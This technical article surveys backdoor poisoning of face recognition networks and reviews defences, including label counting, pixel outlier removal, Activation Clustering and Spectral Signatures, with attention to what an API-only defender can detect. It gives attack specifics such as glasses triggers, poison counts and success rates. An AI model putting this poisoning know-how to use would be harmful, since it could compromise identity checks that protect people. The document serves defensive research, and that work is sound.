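# Backdoor defences for face recognition and the limits of API-only access

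## How face recognition is backdoored and what a defender can see

Face recognition software identifies the person in an image. Companies use it in place of staff badges, banks use it to log customers in to mobile apps, and border agencies use it to check passports. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular pattern or object, called the trigger, is in the image. If the trigger is a certain pair of glasses, the system works normally until somebody puts them on. It then identifies the wearer as a person the attacker chose in advance, called the target identity.

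*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations of backdoor attacks on neural networks to 2017. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, were still looking for ways to tell whether a network hides a trigger such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Each defence requires the defender to see the training images, the inside of the network or at least its answers. A building owner who rents face matching from a cloud provider sees only the answers, and so cannot use many of the published defences.

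### From a face image to an answer

Modern systems use a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on example images. In closed-set identification, the network chooses one identity from a fixed list of people it learned in training. For an image x, it computes a vector f(x) with one probability for each person on the list and chooses the person with the highest. To add a person to the list, the operator has to retrain at least the last layer of the network. Security systems often add an acceptance threshold. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted a glasses backdoor in a network of this kind. They accepted an answer only if its probability was above 0.85 and otherwise recorded "not sure".

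Face verification works without a list. The question is whether two images show the same person, and the network helps to answer it by turning each face into an embedding, a vector that often has a few hundred numbers. Training moves the embeddings of one person's photographs close together and keeps those of different people apart. Most modern models, according to *AuraMask* (2026), a paper on image filters that disrupt face recognition, learn to optimise cosine distance. For two embeddings a and b this is

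D(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. Two images count as the same person if the distance stays within a tuned threshold. Where the threshold lies depends on which mistakes the operator can live with. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face!*, set theirs so that it would wrongly accept 0.1% of the pairs that show two different people.

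Before a verification system can check anyone against a person, that person must enrol by registering one or more images for later comparison. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, its Rekognition service finds the face in an image, crops and straightens it, and converts it to a "face vector". Rekognition's searchable collections store these vectors, not the images. Enrolment does not change the network's weights, so a customer can buy a finished model and enrol people whose images its maker never had.

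To backdoor closed-set identification, an attacker has to poison the training set. In verification, the attacker can also tamper with the enrolment image, as Li and colleagues did by controlling the light in the room where the victim registered.

### How poisoned images create a backdoor

A poisoned sample is an image that the attacker plants, usually with a false label. Suppose that an attacker takes photographs of many different people, pastes the same glasses on each face and labels all of them as one employee with access to every room. Training looks for the weights that make the total error smallest, and Guo and colleagues write this total as two sums:

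Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean images + Σ L(f(x′), t) over the poisoned images

Here L measures how wrong an answer is, y is the true label, x′ is a poisoned image and t is the target identity. The trainer does not see this split between clean and poisoned images, and minimises the total loss. The poisoned faces have little in common except the glasses, so the network can learn to label them t by associating the glasses with that identity. Large networks have enough spare capacity to learn this extra association and still recognise ordinary faces as before.

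Chen and colleagues considered an attacker on the team that collects images for a company's face-recognition badge system. This insider can add a few files to the training set but knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the training data. To simulate this, they took the YouTube Aligned Face data, which consists of frames from YouTube videos, and dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images. That left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They split these into three separate sets: one for training, one for making poisoned samples, and one for testing, with 10 images of each person. They trained DeepID, a nine-layer network, from scratch for 450 passes. In each pass they drew 90 images of every person, because some people had far more images than others. Without poison, DeepID's accuracy on ordinary test images, called clean accuracy, was 97.83%.

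The smallest attack used a single face photograph as its key. Chen and colleagues made five copies with slight random noise, labelled them as a different person (the target) and added them to the training set. They showed the trained network the original photograph and 20 new noisy versions. The attack success rate, the share of these images that the network identified as the target, was 100% in all ten repetitions, with confidence close to 1. The backdoor is narrow because only images nearly identical to the key trigger it.

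More people can trigger a backdoor that responds to glasses, because anybody can wear them. The team pasted a picture of a pair of glasses on the faces of many people, and 57 poisoned samples with a medium-sized pattern gave an attack success rate of around 90%. Those samples were about 0.01% of the training images. But with 600,000 images spread over 1,283 people, the average person has roughly 470, so 57 planted images would make up about a tenth of the training images for the target identity. For this reason, Guo and colleagues distinguish the poisoning ratio of the whole dataset from that of a single class.

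Ordinary testing does not reveal the glasses backdoor. The backdoored networks had clean accuracies between 97.50% and 98.00%, compared with 97.83% for the clean network. The lowest figure is only 0.33 points below the clean network's, or about 42 of the 12,830 test images. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) conclude more generally that checking accuracy on held-out images cannot reveal a backdoor, because the test images do not contain the trigger. Chen and colleagues also tested wrong keys, meaning different reading glasses and sunglasses, and these never produced the target identity, even when the team ignored the confidence threshold. They tried only a handful of patterns, though, so some other object might still set off the backdoor by accident.

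Inspecting the training images can miss a backdoor, because the attacker can make the trigger faint in the poisoned samples and wear it at full strength later. Blending purple sunglasses into 57 samples at 20% opacity was enough for an attack success rate above 90%. Large black-frame glasses reached only 7.25% under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the sunglasses work better because they cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 samples, every pattern they tried exceeded 90%.

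Real glasses worked less reliably than glasses edited into photographs. Five volunteers posed in one pair of sunglasses and one pair of reading glasses from five angles, giving 50 photographs in all. For each volunteer in turn, the team trained on photographs of the other four plus digitally edited images, then tested on the volunteer left out. With the sunglasses, the attack success rate reached 100% for two of the five people after 40 poisoned samples, but stayed below that for the other three even after 200. With the reading glasses, it reached at least 20% for everyone after 80 samples. Each test used five photographs, so 20% means the attack worked from one angle, which may be enough for an intruder who can tilt his head and try again.

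### What the defender can see

A defender looking for such a backdoor may be the company that collected the images, the buyer of a finished model, or a customer who rents the service over the internet. What they can see varies widely and can be divided into four levels.

At the first level, the defender is the trainer and holds the training data, so she can inspect the images and labels, remove what looks suspicious and train again. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the defender has the entire training set and full control over training. Guo and colleagues stress that this position exists only when the trainer is honest and the attacker has merely tampered with the data. If a company outsources training and the contractor is the attacker, the company can act only after the model is delivered.

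At the second level, called white-box access, the defender has the finished network and can inspect its weights and activations (the numbers that an inner layer produces for a given image). The defender can also compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input pixel or a weight changed slightly. With gradients, a defender can work out which small change to an image would push it towards a given identity, and use this to search for the trigger. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) assumes a defender with full white-box access but no training data.

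At the third level, the defender has only an API, an interface that accepts images and returns answers that include numbers. In a closed-set system, these may be the probabilities for all identities, which the detector in *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) relies on. Face matching services may return a similarity score or the embedding itself. Li and colleagues got embeddings from one commercial system, Clarifai, and computed the similarity themselves. The amount of detail can depend on a setting. According to AWS's developer guide, Rekognition's comparison function returns only faces with a similarity of at least 80% by default, so a caller who keeps the default doesn't get similarity scores for the other faces.

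At the fourth level, the API returns only a decision. *AEVA* (2021) studies this setting for image classifiers, where the defender submits an image and gets back one label. Verification reveals even less, since "match" or "no match" carries at most one bit of information, while one name out of 1,283 carries at most about 10. Losing the scores makes it harder to find a trigger by trial and error. Suppose a pair of glasses that partly matches the trigger raised the probability of the target identity from 0.01 to 0.40. A defender who sees scores would know he was getting closer. If the API applied a threshold of 0.85 and returned only the decision, he would see "not sure" both times.

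Some methods require access between these levels. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes a defender who cannot see weights or gradients but knows the architecture and can feed inputs directly into the network's head, the final part that turns internal features into class scores. An API customer who can submit only photographs cannot do this.

An API-only defender also sees less than the operator of the same API. Guo and colleagues describe defences that screen incoming images for a trigger before the network processes them. The operator can apply such a filter to every image sent to the service, including the intruder's photograph. An outside customer sees only the images he submits himself, which are unlikely to include the intruder's.

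At any of the four levels, a defender may or may not also have clean reference data, which are images the defender trusts to be free of poison. Two further methods illustrate this. *PSBD* (2024) looks for poisoned samples in a training set, and *MM-BD* (2022) examines a trained classifier without access to the training set.

| Work | What the defender sees | Clean reference data |
|---|---|---|
| *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* | Training set, with control over training | None |
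| *PSBD* | Training set, with control over training | A limited set without labels |
| *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* | The trained classifier, with full access | A labelled set with images from all classes |
| *MM-BD* | The trained classifier | None needed for detection |
| *Prompting the Unseen* | Confidence scores from queries | 1%, 5% or 10% of the test dataset |
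| *AEVA* | Final labels from queries | 40 images for each class |

The last row shows that a defence can require little access but a lot of data. Forty trusted images for each of the 1,283 people in Chen and colleagues' system would be more than 51,000 photographs. The company that enrolled those people might have them, but an outside auditor probably would not.

### Whose box is black

Chen and colleagues also tried three defences against their own attack. They counted the training images under each label to see whether the target identity had suspiciously many. They measured each training image's distance from the average image and discarded the most distant ones. Finally, they took a network whose earlier layers had learned from faces presumed clean and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned set. None of the defences was effective, though the third made some of the attacks harder.

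The paper calls its setting "black-box" because the attacker does not know the network's architecture and has not seen the training data. The defender in these experiments held the whole training set and trained the network, so this result is not about defenders who have only an API.

Li and colleagues use the word in the same sense. Their attacker cannot see into the network or touch the training database and gets only decisions back. Their literature review makes the misreading more likely. They list several defences, object that these need access to either the network or the training data, and in the next sentence report that Chen and colleagues found three defences ineffective "under this scenario". A reader could easily conclude that the three had failed when tested without access to the network or the data. Li and colleagues were repeating the earlier finding and had not rerun the tests.

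The term "black-box" is no more reliable in other papers. Guo and colleagues do apply it to the defender, and define a black-box defence as one that observes only the model's inputs and outputs. *PSBD* places both attacker and defender in a "black-box context", although its defender controls the whole training process. Gao and colleagues compare 27 defences and mark ten as black-box, including Neural Cleanse, a method that tries to reconstruct the trigger. Li and colleagues count Neural Cleanse among the methods that need the network or its training data. Gao and colleagues recommend that every study of a defence state what its defender can do, and because usage varies this much, readers have to look for that statement before comparing any two results.

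Chen and colleagues' experiments show that three simple defences missed the backdoor even with full access to the training data and the network. A defender with only an API could not run any of the three, because one counts the training labels, one measures the distance of training images, and one retrains the network's last layer. This is not evidence against methods that work from queries alone, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

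A defence that runs but misses the backdoor needs a better method, perhaps a finer test for outliers. If the defence cannot run because the customer lacks its input, the provider would have to share that input, such as the label counts, or run the check itself and report the result. For these three defences, the API customer would need both a better method and the provider's help, since the provider's own check could miss the backdoor just as Chen and colleagues' did.

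## Counting training images per identity

The simplest of the three defences that Chen and colleagues tried needs only the list of training labels. The defender counts the images filed under each identity and flags any identity with unusually many. She then inspects those images by hand or removes enough of them to bring the count back to normal.

The check assumes that the poison makes the target identity stand out by its image count. When an attacker plants n images with the target's label, that identity's count rises from c to c + n and every other count stays the same. If the clean counts are close together, the increase is easy to see.

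### Why Chen and colleagues rejected the check

In the YouTube data, some people had many more images than others before Chen and colleagues added any poison, so a large count was no sign of an attack. They based their argument on this skew and did not test counting with a threshold. They published neither a detection rate nor the counts, so a reader cannot work out how often counting would have caught their attacks.

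These rough estimates are calculated from the published totals and are not results from the paper. The 57 poisoned samples of the glasses attack would raise an average identity from about 468 images to about 525, an increase of 12%. An attacker who can choose the target could pick someone with the dataset's minimum of 100 images, who would then have 157, still about a third of the average. Larger attacks are easier to notice. At 577 samples, the number at which all the faint glasses patterns worked, an average identity would more than double to 1,045 images. Whether that is unusual depends on the image counts for each identity, which are unpublished.

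Other face datasets are also skewed. *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026) lists "heavy long-tail imbalance" among the flaws that collecting faces from the web inevitably introduces. *ScoreMix* (2025), a paper on synthetic training faces, gives the number of images per identity for two public datasets:

| Dataset | Smallest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Largest |
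|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 2 | 18 | 27 | 48 | 802 |
| WebFace4M (about 206,000 people) | 1 | 6 | 11 | 24 | 1,497 |

In both datasets, 57 extra images would be a large addition for a typical person. The median identity would rise to 84 in CASIA-WebFace and to 68 in WebFace4M, well above the upper quartile but far below the largest clean count. (The attack needed 57 samples on the YouTube data, and a network trained on these datasets might need more or fewer.)

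A common rule of thumb treats a value as an outlier if it lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. For CASIA-WebFace this puts the limit at 93 images, so an attacker could add 57 poisoned images to the median identity without crossing it. For WebFace4M the limit is 51, so 57 poisoned images would push any identity over it. But the rule would also flag every clean identity with more than 51 images. If those were only 5% of the people in WebFace4M, the defender would have to inspect about 10,300 identities. In the larger WebFace42M, which has 42.5 million images of 2 million people according to *LVFace* (2025), flagging even the top 1% would mean inspecting 20,000 identities.

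A reviewer who opened the target's folder might still catch this kind of attack, because the planted images show other people under the target's name. However, web collection also produces mislabelled images and identities that wrongly merge two people. Like a poisoned identity, a merged one has too many images and more than one face.

Trimming does little if the defender discards images at random. Cutting the average target identity from 525 images back to 468 would remove 57 images, only about six of them poisoned. Chen and colleagues trained on only 90 images of each person per pass. For an average target, about ten of those would be poisoned, and the backdoor still formed. This doesn't fully test trimming, because the team drew a new set of images for each pass and could use all the planted images over the whole training run.

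### Where a count would work

Counting images per person works much better for the defender when the dataset is small and each person has a similar number of images. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) backdoored networks that recognised ten volunteers. They trained on 80% of their 535 clean photographs, which is 428 images or about 43 per person. They define the injection rate as m/(n + m), where m is the number of poisoned images and n the number of clean ones. At a rate of 25%, about 143 poisoned images carry the target's label, so an average target would go from 43 images to 186, more than four times the normal count. At 15%, the lowest rate in the range they describe as sufficient, the target would have about 2.8 times the normal count.

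Uneven numbers of clean photographs per person could not have hidden the target's extra images. Each volunteer had at least 40 clean photographs, so no one could have had more than 175 of the 535. If the training split took 80% of each person's photographs, no one had more than 140 clean training images. Even a target with the minimum of 32 would have reached 175 at the 25% poisoning rate, more than anyone else. Wenger and colleagues tested four defences more elaborate than counting, but did not test counting itself.

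The check should therefore suit a company that photographs every employee the same number of times. With exactly 20 images each, even five extra would be obvious. But an insider who knew about the check could keep the total unchanged by replacing some of the target's genuine images.

Attacks that keep correct labels do not raise the target's image count either. If an attacker edits the trigger into 57 of the target's own 468 photographs, the count is still 468, and a reviewer finds only the right person in them. Such an attack is harder to make work, because the network can already identify these images from the face and is less likely to learn the trigger. Wenger and colleagues say that clean-label poisoning, their term for this kind of attack, usually affects a specific set of images and does not generalise through a trigger. Counting cannot detect such an attack when it does succeed, nor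 can it detect tampering with a person's enrolment photograph, as Li and colleagues did with lighting.

### Why an API customer cannot count

An API-only defender has no training labels. He can count how often the system returns each name, but those frequencies depend on the photographs he submits. If he sends 100 photographs of each of ten people, an accurate system returns each name about 100 times, whether it learned that person from 30 images or 3,000. For a person c, the expected share of answers is

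share(c) = Σ q(j) · P(answer c | photograph of j)

where the sum runs over all the people j in the submitted photographs, and q(j) is the share of photographs that show person j. In an accurate system, P is close to 1 when j and c are the same person and close to 0 otherwise. The sum is then roughly q(c), which the customer chose himself.

The training counts can affect these frequencies only through the system's mistakes. A network that saw one person far more often than others may favour that name when unsure. But Chen and colleagues' clean network made only about 280 mistakes on 12,830 test images, spread over 1,283 possible names. The team had also balanced the identities in every training pass, which would weaken any such bias. If the API returns probabilities, the customer has more information, and a separate line of research tries to use it.

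### Inferring training proportions from queries

Property inference, also called distribution inference, means working out a general fact about a training set from the trained model. Researchers mostly study it as a privacy attack, for example by a competitor who wants to know the make-up of a company's customers. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes the original problem as deciding whether a group makes up a fraction t₀ of the training data or a larger fraction t₁. A backdoor auditor could in principle ask the same question about one identity's share.

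Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, developed a method that needs only queries to the target model. The investigator first collects data similar to the training data and makes two sets of samples, one for each candidate proportion. He trains several local models on each, then submits the same inputs to the local models and the target. For a local model N and the target M, he computes the average over all inputs x of

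Σ N(x)_c · log( N(x)_c / M(x)_c )

where the sum runs over the classes c and N(x)_c is the probability that N gives to class c. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is small when the two models give similar probabilities. The investigator compares the target with every pair of local models, one from each candidate proportion, and chooses the proportion whose models are closer overall.

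Suri and colleagues tested this on networks trained with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. For networks that detect smiles, the method could tell whether women made up 50% or 20% of the training images with 89.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For networks that detect open mouths, its accuracy was only 56.8% in telling whether 50% or 20% of the training images showed people with wavy hair. They also found that attacks could work when the API returned only labels.

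These tests involved a difference of 30 percentage points. In Chen and colleagues' data, 57 poisoned samples would raise an average identity's share of the training set from about 0.078% to 0.087%, a difference roughly 3,000 times smaller.

The investigator also has to know the candidate proportions in advance. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, still calls it standard to assume that the attacker knows the underlying data distribution and both candidate versions of it, and has to find out only which one the trainer used. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) likewise relies on auxiliary datasets with different proportions and on locally trained models. An outside auditor looking for a backdoor this way would have to know roughly how many clean images each person had, and would need a separate comparison for every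 possible target because he does not know whom the backdoor attacker chose.

Ramakrishna and Dán (2022) come closest to counting labels in *Inferring Class Label Distribution of Training Data from Classifiers*, where they estimate the share of every class directly. They train many small networks on data with known class shares. A second network, the meta-classifier, learns to predict those shares from each small network's weights and its accuracy on each class. For a task that sorts people into two income groups, they trained the meta-classifier on 800 small networks. Its lowest average squared error was 0.016, or a typical error of about 9 percentage points in each group's share. This is much too coarse to detect 57 images in 600,000.

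An API customer could not run this method, because the meta-classifier takes the target model's weights as input. A customer with labelled photographs of everyone could measure the accuracy for each class, but Chen and colleagues' test set has ten images per person, so that accuracy can change only in steps of 10 percentage points.

The method also scales badly with the number of classes. Ramakrishna and Dán tested at most four, and say that the number of training sets the method needs grows exponentially. If the shares vary in steps of 5%, there are 231 possible combinations for three classes, 1,771 for four and about 10 million for ten. An auditor could narrow the search with prior knowledge, but a face recognition system may have more than a thousand classes.

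Balancing the training data may hide the original proportions, but the evidence is mixed. Suri and colleagues found that re-sampling the data could be a highly effective defence against their kind of inference. Ramakrishna and Dán could still recover the original shares from the weights of two-class networks trained on census data, even after the trainer had balanced the classes by repeating records from the smaller one. They suggest that the repetition leaves weights similar to those from the unbalanced data. Neither experiment resembles a network trained on 1,283 identities with 90 images of each per pass.

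Investigators can infer a group's share of the training set more precisely from queries if they can also plant data in that set. Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues (2022), in *SNAP*, add examples from the group with a false label. These examples change the model's answers for the whole group if it is small, but affect a larger group less. On US census data, they could distinguish a group share of 1% from 3.5% with 96% accuracy after poisoning 0.4% of the training set. They can also search for the exact share without a list of candidate values. But the investigator must know the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the size of the training set. *Property Inference From Poisoning* (2021) needs only predicted labels from the model, but the investigator must also contribute part of the training data.

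An auditor would have to plant 0.4% of the training images. In a training set of 600,000, that is 2,400 images, about 42 times as many as the attacker needed for the glasses backdoor. A provider willing to allow this could more easily give the auditor the label counts.

*Updates-Leak* (2019) estimates the classes in a batch of new training data. With 100 new images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, its error was 2.5 times lower than random guessing. According to Ramakrishna and Dán, the method needs query access both before and after the update. A customer who saved the system's answers before the poisoning might be able to use it, but someone who starts auditing afterwards has no earlier answers to compare.

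Even a perfect estimate would give the customer only the counts the trainer already has. With data as skewed as Chen and colleagues', the customer still would not know whether an identity with 525 images had 57 too many.

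## Looking for outliers in images and activations

The second defence that Chen and colleagues tried looks at the images instead of the label counts. It treats each training image x as a long list of pixel values, averages all the training images to get x̄, and measures how far each image lies from that average:

d(x) = √( Σ (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)² )

where the sum runs over all the pixel values j. The defender then discards the images with the largest distances. Chen and colleagues discarded the farthest 5%, which they considered a large share for a practical detector. They tried this against two of their attacks: the one that plants noisy copies of a single photograph, and the one that blends faint glasses into many faces. The test removed none of the poisoned samples in either case. Since 5% of 600,000 is 30,000, a defender would lose roughly 30,000 clean photographs and keep the entire backdoor.

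### Why pixel distance misses the poison

The paper does not explain this result, but the formula suggests a reason. The distance adds up differences over the whole image, so changes that affect many pixels dominate it. Face datasets contain many such changes. *MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) points out that photographs of one person can differ in clarity, background, lighting, posture and expression. Glasses, by contrast, change only the pixels around the eyes.

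Suppose, as a rough example, that the glasses cover a tenth of the image and differ from the skin beneath them by 100 levels on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. At 20% opacity, they shift those pixels by 20 levels. A lamp that brightens every pixel by 20 levels moves the image about three times as far. The glasses may even bring a photograph closer to the average.

The single-photograph attack is even harder to spot this way. Its poisoned samples are copies of an ordinary portrait with noise of at most five levels per pixel value. Only their label is wrong, and the formula does not use labels.

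However, the result for this attack is weak evidence by itself. Chen and colleagues do not say how many poisoned samples they planted for the outlier test. If they used five copies of one portrait, as in their main experiment, all five would lie at almost the same distance from the average, so the test would probably keep or discard them together, and any ordinary portrait has a 95% chance of being kept. The result for the glasses is stronger evidence. If there were 57 samples on different faces, discarding 5% of the images at random would remove about three of them, so the test did no better than chance.

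Two other teams had little success with raw pixels, even on much simpler images. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), not the group behind the glasses attack, tried to separate clean from poisoned handwritten digits by their pixels. With 10% of each class poisoned, they sorted 58.6% of the images correctly, while calling every image clean would have scored 90%. Accuracy rose to 90.8% when a third of each class was poisoned. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found that small photographs of animals and vehicles vary too much for the poison to stand out in the pixels. Both teams got far better results by applying similar statistics to the network's activations.

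Tran and colleagues argue that training amplifies whatever helps predict the label. A trigger predicts the target identity almost perfectly, so the later layers should respond to it strongly, even if it covers only a few pixels. Lighting and background are much weaker predictors, so they should affect those layers less.

### Activation Clustering

The method of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues assumes that a backdoored network identifies genuine photographs of the target by the target's own features, but gives poisoned images the target label by combining the trigger with features of the person actually shown. The two groups should therefore produce different activations.

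The defender trains the network on the untrusted data, feeds every training image back through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. She groups these vectors by label and compresses each to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a standard way of reducing data to a few components. A procedure called k-means then divides each class into two clusters, A and B. It looks for the division that minimises

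Σ ‖aᵢ − μ_A‖² over cluster A + Σ ‖aᵢ − μ_B‖² over cluster B

where aᵢ is the compressed vector for image i, and μ_A and μ_B are the centres of the clusters. This always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender needs a rule to decide whether one of them is poison. The paper offers three.

The quickest rule compares the sizes of the two groups. In the team's tests, clean classes usually split about evenly, and at worst 70 to 30, while classes with 15% poisoned data split 85 to 15.

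Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the clusters separate. For one image it is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other images in its own cluster and b is the average distance to those in the other cluster. The defender averages this score over the class. Clean classes scored 0.11 or lower and most poisoned classes scored 0.15 or higher, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

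The rule that worked best was exclusionary reclassification. The defender retrains the network without the suspect cluster, then uses the new network to classify the images in that cluster. If fewer images keep their given label than receive the most common other label, the defender treats the cluster as poison.

With exclusionary reclassification, the method was close to perfect on the team's three datasets. It correctly sorted 99.97% of the images of handwritten digits, where the trigger was a small pattern in the corner, at a poison rate of 10%. It made no mistakes on traffic signs, where the trigger was a picture of a sticky note, or on film reviews, where it was an added signature. To see whether natural variety within a class would confuse the clustering, the team also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and planted 4s, 5s and 6s in it, and accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

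Exclusionary reclassification works well when the poison comes from a few classes, because p is then large. These tests do not cover poison spread across many classes, which can happen in face recognition. If 57 poisoned samples show 57 different people and the network identifies each correctly, every other label gets only one image, so p is 1. A single genuine photograph of the target in the cluster would then raise l/p to 1, and the cluster would no longer count as poison. The defender could instead compare cluster sizes, since 57 poisoned samples make up about 11% of an average target's 525 images and would stand out if the clusters separated cleanly.

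### Spectral Signatures

Tran and colleagues score individual images instead of forming clusters. For the n images with a given label, let R(xᵢ) be the activations of a late layer for image i and R̂ their average. The defender subtracts R̂ from each vector, stacks the results in a matrix and computes its top right singular vector v. This is the direction in which the activations vary most. The outlier score of image i is

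τᵢ = ( (R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v )²

The defender removes the images with the highest scores from each class and retrains the network from scratch.

To see why v should point towards the poison, let ε be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the difference between the average clean and the average poisoned activations, and Σ_D and Σ_W the covariance matrices of the two groups, which describe how each varies around its own average. The covariance of the whole class is

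Σ_F = (1 − ε) Σ_D + ε Σ_W + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ

The last term stretches the data along Δ. If Δ is large enough, this becomes the main direction of variation, and the poisoned images lie far out along it. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if ε is below one half and

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. They did not try to optimise the constant 6, so the condition is only a rough guide. For a target with 57 poisoned images out of 525, it requires the averages to lie about 7.4σ apart. With 1% poison, the distance rises to about 24σ.

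The proof also requires many more images per class than there are numbers in each activation vector. CIFAR-10, the dataset of small pictures the team used to test the method, has 5,000 images per class. Half the people in CASIA-WebFace have 27 or fewer images, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, although the method might still work.

On CIFAR-10, the team planted 250 or 500 images with a small coloured mark, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. In most runs, fewer than ten remained after filtering. In one run, 500 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 92.0%. The filter removed all 500, and the rate fell to zero after retraining. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but the backdoor had not formed fully. Its success rate was 74.2% before filtering and 2.0% afterwards, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. When the team merged cats and dogs into one class to increase the natural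 variation, the success rate after filtering never exceeded 0.3%.

The filter would remove many clean images from a face dataset. The defender does not know which class is the target, so she filters every class, removing 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images she thinks it could contain. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, but Chen and colleagues' dataset has 1,283 people. Allowing for 57 poisoned images per person would mean removing about 86 images of each, or 110,000 altogether, and would leave 14 images of someone who had 100.

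### Ten volunteers and seven objects

Neither method's original tests included faces or triggers that a person can wear. Wenger and colleagues tested both methods on faces with wearable triggers. They photographed their ten volunteers with a phone, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Of the 3,205 photographs, 2,670 show one of the objects. To train a backdoored network, the team added photographs showing one object, all labelled as the target, to the clean training photographs until they made up 25% of the set. They repeated this with each volunteer as the target.

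Because the team had so few photographs, they started from networks already trained on large face datasets, replaced the last layer and adjusted only the last two layers. In a VGG16 network, attacks using six of the objects succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. Attacks using the earrings succeeded 69% of the time, because earrings sit at the edge of the face, where these networks are less sensitive. The team left the earrings out of the defence tests.

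They then ran the original code for both methods, along with two other defences, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, which also performed poorly. The table gives the share of poisoned images each method found, averaged over the ten targets. The correlations are between the activations for clean photographs and those for photographs of people wearing the object.

| Trigger | Found by Spectral Signatures | Found by Activation Clustering | Correlation, last convolutional layer | Correlation, last fully connected layer |
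|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 44% | 43% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Sunglasses | 41% | 47% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Tattoo, outline | 43% | 54% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 44% | 48% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| White tape | 41% | 41% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Bandana | 45% | 42% | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Removing the images that Spectral Signatures found and retraining the network cut the attack success rate by less than 2%. The size of the attack helps to explain this. If the filter removed 45% of the roughly 143 poisoned images and no clean ones, about 79 would remain, or 16% of the smaller training set, which is still enough for a successful attack.

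Activation Clustering did worse, wrongly flagging 58% to 74% of clean images, and it was more likely to flag a clean image than a poisoned one. If those rates apply to the whole training set, deleting everything it flagged would have raised the poisoned share above 25%. The results also varied widely with the choice of target, with standard deviations of 17 to 31 percentage points.

### What the overlap explains

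Wenger and colleagues attribute these failures to overlapping activations. The measured correlations range from 0.33 to 0.86, where 1 means that two sets of activations rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The team suspects that real objects, unlike artificial patches of pixels, resemble things the network has already learned from clean photographs. For example, three of the volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs.

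The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Two vectors with thousands of numbers can agree in most of them and differ consistently in a few, and Spectral Signatures needs only one direction that separates the groups. The sunglasses have the lowest correlations in the table, yet Spectral Signatures found no more of the sunglasses images than of the others. Wenger and colleagues also published no correlations for artificial triggers, so readers cannot tell whether 0.33 or 0.86 is unusually high. It is also unclear which networks they measured, because the main text refers to backdoored models in general, while the table's caption mentions a single VGG16 network with a sunglasses backdoor. If the caption is right, the sunglasses were the only active trigger, and the other values describe objects that the network had not been trained to treat as triggers.

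The high poisoning rate may matter more. The poisoned images were 25% of the whole training set and all had the same label, so they made up about 77% of an average target's images. The proof for Spectral Signatures assumes that less than half of the class is poisoned. The silhouette rule of Activation Clustering flags the smaller of two distinct clusters, on the assumption that the attacker cannot poison more than half the class. If the clustering had separated these images perfectly, that rule would have flagged the genuine photographs. Wenger and colleagues do not say which of the three rules they used, so it is uncertain how much this contributed to the false positives.

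The training procedure could also have reduced the separation. Most of the network's layers had been trained on other face photographs and stayed fixed, so only the last two could adapt to the trigger. The team also planted backdoors in larger systems, with up to 500 identities. The attack success rate stayed above 95% with the sunglasses and the bandana, but the team reports no results for either defence at that scale.

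Sun and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures on larger face datasets, one with 62 people and 72 images of each, the other with 270 people and 500 images of each. They were testing it against their own attack, whose trigger is a make-up style that an image generator adds to the face. The attack varies the make-up between images to scatter the activations. The outlier scores of clean and poisoned images overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. The paper shows this in a plot and gives no detection rate.

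This experiment has the same imbalance as the volunteer study. The poisoned images made up 10% of the whole dataset and again all had one label. If the team drew them evenly from everyone, those images would make up nearly 90% of the target's images in the smaller dataset and about 97% in the larger. Neither study tests the methods against an attack like the one with 57 glasses samples, where most of the target's images are genuine.

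### Whether poisoned images have to separate

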